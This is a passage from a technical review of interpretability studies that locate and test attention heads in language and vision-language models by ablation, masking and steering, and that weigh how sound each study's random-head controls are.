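The term $\delta z_u$ is the change in the output logits when only $u$ is removed, and $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the further change from removing $u$ when $S$ has already been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to words to which the intact model assigns high probability. If removing a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 after $S$ is removed, the head's score is 0.8. A head with an effect of 0.9 in both cases matters, but its score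 is zero because it isn't a backup for $S$.

In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring the heads only after removing $S$, with the same measure of size, gave a lower figure of 0.758, because that test also picks out heads that matter even when $S$ is present. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 0.40, so the method was not simply responding to a damaged model.

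The method requires researchers to already know the main heads, and its ranking still contains false positives. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, and the average precision, which measures how well the ranking places backups above other candidates, was 0.557.

The same comparison would work for the routes in a vision-language model. Researchers could block the question words from the image and measure how far performance falls, first with the direct route open and then with it closed. In natural recognition, Salazar and colleagues found a drop of 2.7 points with the direct route open. A much larger drop with it closed would show that the link between the question words and the image is a backup.

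### Choosing the intervention

To find out which route a model uses, researchers should use states from two ordinary inputs to give the routes conflicting information, then check which route's information the answer matches. The inputs should differ in the fact of interest, because the test can't detect what they share. To test whether the model needs a route, researchers should block it in every layer and also block the special tokens that could carry information around it. Unchanged accuracy alone never shows that the model doesn't use the route, so if accuracy holds, they should repeat the test with the likely backup route blocked too. To test whether a route is sufficient, they should remove the information everywhere else and supply it through that route alone.

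## Finding and removing attention heads in a small model trained from scratch

Wu and colleagues' claim is about individual heads, so they had to analyze those as well as layers and routes. They selected heads by saliency, set their outputs to zero, and measured how much worse the model then predicted the word. The two types of head they looked for come from an earlier study of how language models find information in a prompt.

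### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a two-step process in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. A gather head collects the content of each option at the option's last token, a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to the line breaks, mostly the one that ends the correct option, and copies the information needed for the answer. Looking up an entry in a list works the same way. In an example from *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a gather head combines "scallops" and "50" at the end of their line, and an aggregate head later finds that line when the model is prompted for the value of "scallops".

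To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of the model until its MMLU accuracy collapsed. They kept the first 18 layers, the smallest version that still worked, and zeroed the heads in its last two layers one at a time. Two heads stood out, a gather head in layer 16 and an aggregate head in layer 17. With only these two heads left in those layers, accuracy was 66%. Without either one, it was about 25%, which is chance.

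The intact model depends much less on the gather and aggregate heads. On a lookup task with 20 entries, the full model scored 85.6%, but it scored 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. A single head became a complete bottleneck only after the researchers had removed the other heads that might have done the same work.

Bick and colleagues also tested whether the links they had identified were sufficient. They used masks to let the gather heads attend only within an option and the aggregate heads attend only to the options' last tokens. Accuracy stayed the same, so these links were sufficient, given all the layers before them.

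Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in state-space models, which may help explain how Wu and colleagues' Mamba-2 models might use the scene. One of the models they studied, Llamba-8B, has Mamba-2 layers, but it was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B and has its gather and aggregate heads in the same two layers as that model, so it may have inherited them. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the older Mamba design, has them in layers 35 and 36 of 64. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba recalls information differently from transformers. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models studied, since Arora's team trained networks of up to three layers on artificial tasks. A small Mamba-2 trained on child speech differs too much from both groups of models for either finding to settle how it works.

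### The criteria, and the horse example

Wu and colleagues adapted both types to prompts in which a single noun in the scene matters. For each head, they computed the saliency of every link, the attention weight $A_{t,t'}$ multiplied by its gradient $g_{t,t'}$. Let $e$ be the position of the painted horse and $T$ the position of "the". An aggregate head is one with at least 30% of its saliency on the link between them:

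$$\frac{|A_{T,e}\,g_{T,e}|}{\sum_{t,t'} |A_{t,t'}\,g_{t,t'}|} \ge 0.3$$

A gather head has at least 30% of its saliency on the links that bring information from earlier tokens to the horse.

The horse prompt has 12 tokens, including two that mark the speaker, so each head has 78 links. If saliency were spread evenly, each link would have 1.3% of it, so a threshold of 30% on one link is demanding. It is less demanding for gather heads, because five links count towards it.

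The definitions also favour finding gather heads early and aggregate heads late. In the last layer, a link can affect the next word only if it ends at "the", because no later layer can carry information there from other positions. If the loss covers only that word, no head in the last layer can be a gather head. But this doesn't explain why most aggregate heads turned up around layers 7 and 8 rather than 11 and 12.

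Ma describes a grid of heads with a row for each layer, numbered from 1 to 12, and a column for each head. When each head is scaled separately, gather heads appear as horizontal strips, mostly in layers 1–4, and aggregate heads as single dots, mostly in layers 7–9. When the whole model shares one scale, aggregate heads are much easier to see than gather heads, and often only one or a few stand out. In the horse prompt, the head that stands out is head 8 of layer 7, whose dot marks the link from the painted horse to "the". Most prompts are less clear-cut, and by the end of training an average of 6.7 heads per prompt met the criterion.

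### Removing the heads

For each prompt, Wu and colleagues zeroed all the heads of one type and measured the surprisal of the right word. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer, leaving out any that met either criterion. These are the averages for the 12-layer Transformer trained on child-directed speech:

| Type removed | Training step | Heads per prompt | Average layer | Surprisal without them | Surprisal without random heads | Surprisal, untouched |
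|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 500 | 0.07 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| Aggregate | 5,000 | 2.28 | 7.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Aggregate | 10,000 | 5.09 | 7.28 | 5.86 | 5.29 | 5.30 |
| Aggregate | 20,000 | 6.71 | 7.52 | 5.62 | 4.76 | 4.77 |
| Gather | 5,000 | 0.35 | 3.32 | 6.37 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Gather | 10,000 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.30 |
| Gather | 20,000 | 5.76 | 3.59 | 4.69 | 4.79 | 4.77 |

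At step 20,000, surprisal was 0.86 higher with the aggregate heads removed than with random heads removed. If surprisal was calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right word was roughly 1 in 280 without the aggregate heads and 1 in 120 without the random heads, a difference of about 2.4 times. Removing random heads made almost no difference to surprisal.

The effect grew during training, and not only because more heads qualified. The difference from the control per head was about 0.05 at step 5,000, 0.11 at step 10,000 and 0.13 at step 20,000. Ma adds that saliency in layers 7–9 began to rise at around step 4,500, just as co-occurrence started to become less predictive of which words had the largest gain. This timing would fit a model that first learns which words go together and then develops heads to look them up, but it is weak evidence because many things change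 in a network at the same time.

The model did slightly better with the gather heads removed than it did untouched. Ma attributes this to the model needing only one step here. The answer depends on a single scene token, so a head at "the" can read it directly, whereas an MMLU option ties a letter to several words that the model must first combine. This explanation is plausible, but it limits the finding, because the model might well need gather heads if the scene contained a red book and a blue ball and the child's remark called for the colour of the book.

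As with the tuned-lens readout, these figures cover only matched prompts, so they don't show how removal affects the grounding information gain. If the heads carry the scene's noun, removing them should make "horse" no less likely on the spoon prompt, and perhaps more likely, because they would no longer promote "spoon". If surprisal also rose by 0.86 on that prompt, the heads would be helping the model predict nouns in general, and the gain would be unchanged.

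### How far the selection explains the result

Saliency estimates how removing a link changes the loss. The loss here is surprisal, which Wu and colleagues also measured after removing the heads they chose, so a rise in surprisal might seem inevitable.

The estimate for a whole head follows from the estimate for a link. Zeroing a head's output is equivalent to setting all its attention weights to zero, so to a first approximation the change in surprisal is

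$$\Delta s \approx -\sum_{t,t'} A_{t,t'}\,g_{t,t'}$$

This depends on the size and sign of the head's saliency, but the criterion depends on neither because it is a share of absolute values. The hypothetical heads below show how much the two can differ.

| Head | Saliency from "horse" to "the" | Total saliency | Share | Chosen? | Largest predicted rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.01 | 60% | Yes | 0.01 |
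| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | Yes | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20% | No | 2.0 |

A set of heads like A would pass the criterion, but removing them would make no difference. Some chosen heads could even work against the right word, and removing those would lower surprisal. Removing the gather heads didn't raise surprisal, even though Wu and colleagues chose them with the same gradient and 30% threshold.

The result is less surprising given Ma's maps, which show that some aggregate heads have far more saliency than the rest. For those heads, the gradient already predicts a sizeable change. Removing them shows the direction of that change and that the effect remains when the heads are removed completely, which a first-order estimate can't guarantee. Removal may still understate their contribution because of self-repair, which Rushing (2024) found in several models, including GPT-2 small.

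Removing heads can't confirm that the damage comes from the link between "horse" and "the". Up to 70% of a chosen head's saliency may lie on other links, and zeroing the head cuts those too. Researchers could separate them with the masks that Bick and colleagues used. They could block only the link from "horse" to "the" in the chosen heads, or leave only that link open, and see which change raises surprisal.

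The random control has a related weakness. Removing the random heads barely affected surprisal, so most of them probably contribute little to this prediction. The larger effect of removing the chosen heads shows that they matter, but removing heads that read "animal" instead of "horse" might also have a larger effect than removing random ones. Heads with equally large saliency on other links would be a stricter control.

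### One set of heads or many

Wu and colleagues chose the heads separately for every prompt, so the average of 6.71 heads could come from seven heads that qualify on nearly every prompt or from 67 heads that each qualify on a tenth of them. In the first case, the model would have a small, reusable mechanism for linking words to scenes. In the second, it would use different heads for different nouns or sentences, and "the aggregate heads" would refer to whichever heads mattered for a given prompt.

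The published examples aren't enough to decide between these. Besides head 8 of layer 7 for the horse, Ma shows head 5 of layer 7 and head 5 of layer 8 as typical aggregate heads. But the team trained five models from different random starting weights, and a head's number in one model has no connection to the same number in another.

Bick and colleagues used a better design, ranking the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the artificial lookup task and then disabling the same heads on other benchmarks. With 20 heads disabled, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 27.3% to 9.4% on school mathematics problems, but only from 68.5% to 64.8% on tests of general knowledge. The same heads therefore contributed to several tasks. For the small model, researchers could choose heads using 50 of the nouns, then test the effect of removing those heads on the other 50. They could also report how often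 each head qualifies without running new experiments.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Wu and colleagues replaced each head's output with zero. Other replacements would answer slightly different questions. Suppose researchers record a head's output at "the" for all 100 nouns in the same template. They can then write its output for the horse scene as an average plus a remainder:

$$o_h(\text{horse}) = \bar{o}_h + d_h(\text{horse})$$

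The average $\bar{o}_h$ is whatever the head contributes regardless of the noun, and $d_h(\text{horse})$ is what it contributes because the noun is "horse".

| Method | What replaces the output | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The model loses both parts |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{o}_h$ | The model loses only what is specific to the horse |
| Resample ablation | $\bar{o}_h + d_h(\text{spoon})$ | The model gets the spoon's part instead of the horse's |

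Zero ablation is the simplest method, but later layers may rely on the head's average output. A head might always add a signal that a noun comes next, and losing it would raise surprisal even if the head carried no information about the horse. Zero can also be an unusual state for the model. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare several replacements in language models and vision transformers. Zero is a normal value for most of the neurons, whose values are spread around it, but not for a minority.

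The choice of ablation method can determine which head seems responsible. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a case involving a feature extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal state into simpler parts. The post doesn't include resample ablation, which its author expected to fall between the other two.

In the small model, mean ablation would show how much of the 0.86 comes from the identity of the noun. If surprisal rose almost as much as with zero ablation, the heads would be carrying information about the horse in particular. If it hardly rose, they would mostly be providing something the model needs for every prompt of that form. Mean ablation also has a drawback, because an average over 100 nouns is a state the model never produces.

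Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one the head produces on another input, so it tests what information the head carries. If outputs from the spoon scene make "spoon" more likely in the horse scene, the heads convey which object is in the scene. The results would also be on the same scale as the grounding information gain. Say the surprisal of "horse" is 4.8 nats with the horse scene and 6.8 with the spoon scene. If giving the aggregate heads in the horse run their outputs from the spoon run raises it to 6.3, those heads account for 1.5 of the 2.0 nats, or 75% of the gain. However, the rise would reflect misleading information about the spoon as well as missing information about the horse. Wu and colleagues already had the 99 mismatched scenes for every template, so this test would have taken little extra work.

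### The image version

For images, Wu and colleagues looked only for aggregate heads and changed the criterion. They added up the saliency of all links from image patches to the position that predicts the word, and required at least 70% or 90% of the total to come from patches inside the object's box.

These thresholds may be no stricter than the 30% for text. Links between words no longer count, so a head that mostly processes the question can qualify based on a small amount of saliency from the image. Also, if the object's box fills 70% of the picture, a head that takes information evenly from the whole picture meets the lower threshold.

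| Threshold | Training step | Heads per prompt | Surprisal without them | Surprisal without random heads | Surprisal, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20,000 | 32.30 | 9.96 | 9.95 | 9.21 |
| 70% | 100,000 | 35.63 | 9.42 | 8.84 | 8.24 |
| 70% | 300,000 | 34.15 | 8.96 | 8.11 | 7.69 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 10.66 | 9.51 | 9.43 | 9.21 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 13.90 | 8.95 | 8.50 | 8.24 |
| 90% | 300,000 | 12.73 | 8.40 | 7.87 | 7.69 |

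At step 300,000 and the 90% threshold, surprisal was 8.40 with the aggregate heads removed, 7.87 with random heads removed as a control, and 7.69 with the model untouched. The difference of 0.53 from the control means that the probability was about 1.7 times lower. The aggregate heads were in layer 8.4 on average, close to where they were in the text model.

The 70% threshold gives a larger difference, 0.85, but it selects a large part of the network. Wu and colleagues describe their Transformer as similar to GPT-2, whose small version has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. If theirs also has 144 heads, the 34 selected are 24% of the total, compared with 5% for the aggregate heads in the text model. If it has only eight heads per layer, they are over a third. A group that large is hard to call specialised. It is also hard to control for, because a layer where more than half the heads qualify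 doesn't have enough others to draw an equal number from. Random removal was also no longer harmless, raising surprisal by 0.42.

At step 20,000, about 32 heads per prompt already met the 70% criterion, yet removing them was no worse than removing random heads (9.96 against 9.95). The effect is therefore absent at this step, although Wu and colleagues describe it as consistent across training. Its absence counts against the objection that selecting by saliency produces the result automatically. It also means that a head can meet the criterion without contributing more than a random head to predicting the word. From step 100,000 to step 300,000, the number of qualifying heads fell slightly while the effect of removing them grew. Across the image results, the number of heads explains little of the variation in grounding information gain, with an R² of 0.25 at the 70% threshold and 0.175 at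 90%. Counting aggregate heads is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model uses a picture.

### The case study of LLaVA-1.5-7B

Wu and colleagues also plotted saliency for LLaVA-1.5-7B and found many heads with the same pattern, in which information flows from an object's patches to the position that predicts its name. They did not select these heads systematically or remove them.

One reason they give is that LLaVA's CLIP features already carry information from language. The vision encoder may also store information about the whole image in a few patches away from the object, where a criterion based on the object's bounding box would miss it. The large number of image tokens also means the analysis takes a lot of computation. Ma adds that it is hard to define one criterion for fairly comparing different vision-language models.

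Wu and colleagues take the LLaVA maps as further support for the view that grounding comes from specialised heads, although they leave systematic detection and causal testing at this scale to future work. Without such tests, the maps are weak support. The heads that met the 70% criterion at step 20,000 in the small image model also had the right pattern, but removing them had no more effect than removing random heads.

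## Finding and testing attention heads in full-scale vision-language models

Wu and colleagues plotted saliency for LLaVA-1.5-7B but didn't test the heads that stood out. Other researchers have tested heads in full-scale models. They usually rank every head by how much it attends to the correct part of an image, then intervene on the top-ranked heads. The choices made in each step affect the outcome, so two teams studying the same model can identify largely different heads.

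### Scoring heads by where they attend

The usual score for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average share of attention that goes from chosen source positions to a target region of the image:

$$S_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|Q_n|}\sum_{t\in Q_n}\sum_{j\in T_n} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $T_n$ is the set of image tokens in the target region, and $Q_n$ is the set of source positions whose attention the researchers record. If the prompt is "Find the truck", $T_n$ contains the tokens inside the truck's box, and $Q_n$ might contain the words of the prompt. A head that sends 30% of its attention from those words to the truck scores 0.30. Unlike the saliency criterion for aggregate heads, this score needs no gradients.

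Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, show that most earlier scores are variants of this formula that differ in three choices:

- Source positions. Researchers can record attention from the prompt or from the answer as the model writes it.
- Sum or maximum. They can add up the attention on the region, or check only whether the head's most-attended token lies inside it. Suppose a truck covers 100 tokens that get 0.3% of the attention each, while one patch of sky gets 5%. The sum is 0.30, but the maximum falls on the sky, so the other method gives 0.
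- Averaging or voting. They can average the score over all examples, or count how often each head ranks among the best. Voting favours a head that does fairly well on most images over one that does extremely well on a few.

To compare these variants, they masked the top 20 heads from each and measured how much worse the model located objects. The choice of source positions made a large difference, and the other two choices made little.

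### Why attention to the image is weak evidence of use

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. Language models often put it on tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as a full stop or the marker at the start of the text. *See What You Are Told* (2025) extends the idea to images, where some tokens also attract a lot of attention without contributing to the task. A head that always attends to the same patch of sky would rank high for image attention regardless of the question.

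Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested the 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend most to the image. They blocked these heads from attending to the image while the model answered four-option questions about what a photograph showed. This had no more effect than blocking random heads in the same layers.

A smaller study, *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It suppressed the heads with the most image attention in PaliGemma-3B. With 20 heads suppressed, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about images stayed at 68%. The study reports no comparison with random heads, so general damage to the model could explain the worse captions.

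### Heads whose attention outlines an object

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads whose attention is both strong and compact. They used 1,000 images, each with a phrase describing one object, and recorded attention from the phrase's last token. They kept only heads that sent more than a minimum share to the image, 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Next, they marked the image tokens with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring ones into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

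$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of marked tokens in cluster $i$. A single cluster gives 0, two equal clusters give 0.69, and ten equal clusters give 2.3. For each image, the ten heads with the lowest entropy got a vote, and the researchers called the heads with the most votes localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 came first.

This method never uses the object's true position, yet the attention maps of heads with more votes overlapped the object better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The researchers then combined the attention maps of three heads and drew a box around the result. On RefCOCO, a standard test of locating described objects, this gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an accuracy of 86.5%. Shikra-7B, which its developers had specially trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%.

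Someone looking at these three heads can therefore tell where the object is. But Park, Choi and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether the model needs the heads.

### Redirecting attention

Gandikota and Bau went further and tried to control a model's answers through its attention heads. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is its average attention from the prompt's last token to the panel being asked about. A head that always attends to panel 1 attends to the right panel for only one question in six, so the score favours heads whose attention moves with the question. They kept the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152, and these 100 are concentrated in layers 20–28.

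They then asked about the whole strip while forcing the 100 gaze heads to attend to one panel. Another language model judged that the answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random other heads gave 14.6%, and redirecting all 1,152 heads produced nonsense and a score of 0.9%. Redirecting localization heads worked better than chance but less well than redirecting gaze heads. With 10 heads in each set, the two sets barely overlapped.

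The method also worked on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed the heads to an object's box and asked what was there, the model named the object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% with other heads. With other heads, the rate was 36.6% for large objects, perhaps because a model is likely to mention a large object anyway.

The best result for comic strips was between 62.7% and 72.9% in six other models, but 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. These last three were trained with the vision encoder fixed while the language model learned to use it, and Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when the two are trained together. If so, the heads that Wu and colleagues saw in LLaVA-1.5-7B may not offer the same control.

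In Qwen2-VL-7B, redirecting random heads gave 0.0%, far below the 16.7% expected by chance. The judge could reject an answer as incoherent or as matching no panel, so an answer that summarised the whole strip could count as a miss. The low score for random heads therefore doesn't show whether redirecting them left the answer unchanged or ruined it.

Steering shows that a set of heads can control the answer when researchers force the heads' attention, but the model may not rely on them in an ordinary run.

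### Masking heads

Park, Choi and colleagues tested how much vision-language models rely on attention heads by masking them. The models had to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. The researchers scored each head by summing its attention from the answer tokens over the object's region, then averaging over examples. They call the top-ranked heads visual retrieval heads.

Masking the top 20 retrieval heads (1.7–2.6% of all heads) lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points across eleven models, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was about 7% with the retrieval heads masked and 86% with the random heads masked. Without its retrieval heads, the model gave the wrong location but still produced properly formatted coordinates, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

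The retrieval heads also seem to come from the underlying language model. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3 but have different vision encoders and training. Masking the heads in each model at the positions of the other's retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT.

The same heads mattered for ordinary questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered scores on seven sets of questions by between 13.9 and 41.3 points, while masking random heads changed the scores by between −4.6 and +2.9. Masking the heads may also have impaired the model's handling of text. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures, it lowered the score by 23.5 points. But when Kadir and Sonntag gave the same model a multiple-choice version, it scored 0.87 with the right picture and 0.73 with a wrong one, a difference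 of only 14 points.

### What a head contributes and what it writes

An attention score does not measure what a head copies. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each head contributes to the answer. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked a head's access to the image by replacing the keys and values it uses for the image tokens with average ones.

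Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. The researchers therefore blocked many combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if head $i$ works normally and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit of the answer, scaled to be 0 when all heads are blocked and 1 when none are. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the contribution of head $i$. This method is called head attribution.

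The coefficients can reveal redundant heads. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the answer, and researchers block each at random half the time. The scaled logit $\pi$ then averages 1 when the first head is unblocked and 0.5 when it is blocked, so the first head's coefficient is the difference, 0.5. The second head has the same coefficient.

A head's coefficient didn't necessarily match how much it attended to the image. Recovering 80% of the logit took fewer heads when they were ranked by coefficient than when they were ranked by attention. But lowering the logit below 20% required blocking many more heads than it took to recover 80%, and the gap was wider in larger models. We would expect this if the models have backup heads. Some heads contributed across many images, and similar objects depended on similar heads, which suggests at least a partly reusable mechanism. Wu and colleagues'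 results don't settle whether their small model has such a mechanism.

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the heads' outputs directly. Each prompt contained several photographs, and the model had to choose a caption for the one that showed, say, a zebra. A pointer head is one that attends most to the right photograph from the word "zebra". To find writer heads, the researchers trained a small network for each head to pick the right photograph out of 1,200 candidates using only that head's output.

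The best pointer head in each of the four models found the right photograph 87–92% of the time, while the best writer heads succeeded 47–60% of the time. Only 35–47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings, so where a head attends poorly predicts how much its output reveals about the photograph.

The small network succeeded 8–10% of the time with the median head. This is about 100 times the chance rate of 1 in 1,200, so most heads' outputs contain information about the right photograph. Finding that information in a head's output therefore can't show that the head matters.

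Park, Yu and colleagues then set heads' outputs to zero while the model read the end of a question about several images. Removing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a weaker effect, and removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random ones. They conclude that the important heads do both. But heads in both rankings may be stronger pointers than those in only one. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores would show whether what they write separately affects accuracy.

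Probing outputs can also identify heads by the kind of task they serve, as Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. For each of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic, they suppressed the 10% of heads whose outputs best predicted that function. Performance fell far more than when they suppressed random heads, in some cases to zero. A score of zero could mean that the model lost one ability or that it stopped giving usable answers. Suppressing a function's heads hurt that function more than suppressing another function's heads did, which favours the first explanation.

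### Twelve ways to find heads in one model

Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads come from different questions, source positions and images, so it is hard to tell why they differ. Kadir and Sonntag tried every combination of these choices on Qwen3-VL-8B:

- Question: an ordinal one ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or a referring one ("Find the truck.").
- Source positions: the prompt's last token, the words of the question, or the answer tokens.
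- Images: strips of comic panels or strips of photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

These choices give 12 settings (2 × 3 × 2). For each setting, they took the 100 highest-scoring heads and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

| What changes | Shared heads out of 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
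| Question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Source positions | 49 | 36–79 |

The medians don't show how much the overlap depends on the source. When the type of question changes, 73–79 heads remain if the source is the question's words, but only 35–37 remain if it is the last token. For referring questions, the sets based on question words and answer tokens share 70–79 heads. The last token, which Gandikota and Bau used as the source, is therefore the main exception.

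### Steering and necessity on the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag gave all 12 sets the same two tests. To measure steering, they showed the model four photographs in a grid and forced a set of heads $S$ to attend to one of them. The score is

$$\mathrm{CERS} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

where $c$ is the option being scored, $d$ is another option, and the arrow shows whose photograph the heads must attend to. Suppose the grid contains a horse and a cow, and the scored option is "horse". If its probability is 0.60 when the heads attend to the horse and 0.25 when they attend to the cow, the score is 0.35. A score of zero means the direction makes no difference, and a negative one means that steering has the opposite effect.

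To measure necessity, they blocked the heads from attending to the image and compared how much a word's probability dropped for a matching photograph and for an unrelated one. Suppose the probability of "horse" falls from 0.99 to 0.85 for a photograph of a horse, and from 0.22 to 0.20 for a photograph of a bridge. The drops are 0.14 and 0.02, so the necessity score (NCS), which is the difference between them, is 0.12.

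The controls were random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, chosen from outside the tested set. Matching the layers matters because heads at some depths may affect the answer more than others whatever they attend to. These are the scores of the 12 sets:

| Question | Source positions | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
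| Ordinal | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.159 |
| Ordinal | Question words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Ordinal | Answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| Referring | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 | −0.132 |
| Referring | Question words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| Referring | Answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.102 |

The column headings name the images used to find the heads. The test images were the same for every set.

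The evidence for necessity is strongest for the two sets from referring questions and question words. Kadir and Sonntag compared them with 250 random sets each, and they scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random average. Both scored higher than all 250, so the chance of ranking that high by luck is 1 in 251, or 0.004. Correcting for 12 comparisons raises this to 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Kadir and Sonntag compared the other sets with only 20 random sets, too few for any of them to pass the corrected test.

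Expressing the effect in standard deviations makes it look larger than it is, because random sets of heads hardly differ from one another in this test. In a repeat run, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to about 0.88. The model usually still recognised the object, so "necessary" here means that the heads contribute something that other heads don't fully replace.

A drop in this score could also come from general damage. Subtracting the probability for an unrelated photograph can't correct for such damage, because that probability is already near chance and can barely fall. Kadir and Sonntag therefore blocked other large groups of heads from the image, including whole layers and 400 random heads. None of these groups scored above 0.025.

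They also ran a stricter test on new grids, hiding from the heads either the photograph that gave the answer or another of the same size. General damage should be the same in both cases. Sets of heads based on question words or answer tokens produced 25–53% of the largest possible effect, compared with at most 1% for sets based on the last token.

### How random heads can steer

No set of discovered heads steered better than its layer-matched random sets. In the photograph setting with referring questions and question words, the discovered heads scored 0.148 and the random sets averaged 0.147. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, even though random sets for the same setting all had the same number of heads in any given layer.

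Kadir and Sonntag criticize earlier studies for using only one random set of heads as a control. According to them, Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with a random set of 100 heads, and Park, Choi and colleagues used a random set of 20. A steering score of 0.17 would look good next to a random set that scored −0.34 but bad next to one that scored +0.84.

The objection is much weaker for masking. The necessity scores of the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of 0.007, so almost any one of those sets would have led to the same conclusion about a score of 0.12. The losses of tens of points that Park, Choi and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to be due to an unusual random draw, although their control heads aren't matched by layer.

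The strength of the steering may explain why random heads do so well. Kadir and Sonntag add a number $\beta$ to the attention scores of the target photograph before the softmax and subtract it from those of the rest of the image. This multiplies the target's weights by $e^{\beta}$ and the others' by $e^{-\beta}$, after which the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to one. On average, discovered heads put about 20% of their attention on the image and random heads about 5%. If a head spreads that attention evenly over four photographs, steering has these effects:

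| Head | $\beta$ | Target photograph | Rest of image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Random | 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Discovered | 3 | 55% | <1% | 44% |
| Random | 3 | 21% | <1% | 79% |
| Either | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Kadir and Sonntag used a $\beta$ of 10,000, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. At that strength, a random head attends to the target just as completely as a discovered one. Both kinds of head also stop attending to the text, even though the method adds nothing to the text's scores. The test then measures the effect of forcing any 100 heads to copy from one photograph, which has little to do with how those heads normally behave.

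In a pilot with $\beta = 3$, Kadir and Sonntag got a different result. The set from referring questions scored 0.869, against an average of −0.103 for its random sets, and the set from question words scored 0.789 against 0.204. Gandikota and Bau's setting also beat its random sets when the heads came from comics (0.308 against −0.134), but not when they came from photographs. With only five random sets per setting, the pilot can't show that discovered heads steer better, but it is a strong reason not to assume the main result holds for weaker steering.

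The main result also doesn't refute the 83.1% accuracy on comic strips. Gandikota and Bau had the model describe a panel freely, whereas Kadir and Sonntag had it choose a letter for a grid of photographs. Gandikota and Bau also tried random sets of heads of various sizes, and accuracy stayed near chance at every size. Repeating their experiment with a few hundred layer-matched random sets would show how unusual 83.1% is.

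Kadir and Sonntag themselves used single random sets of heads on a wider group of tasks, where one random set reached 73% of the steering score of heads found by Gandikota and Bau's method. By Kadir and Sonntag's own argument, another random set could have given a very different percentage.

### Question tokens or answer tokens?

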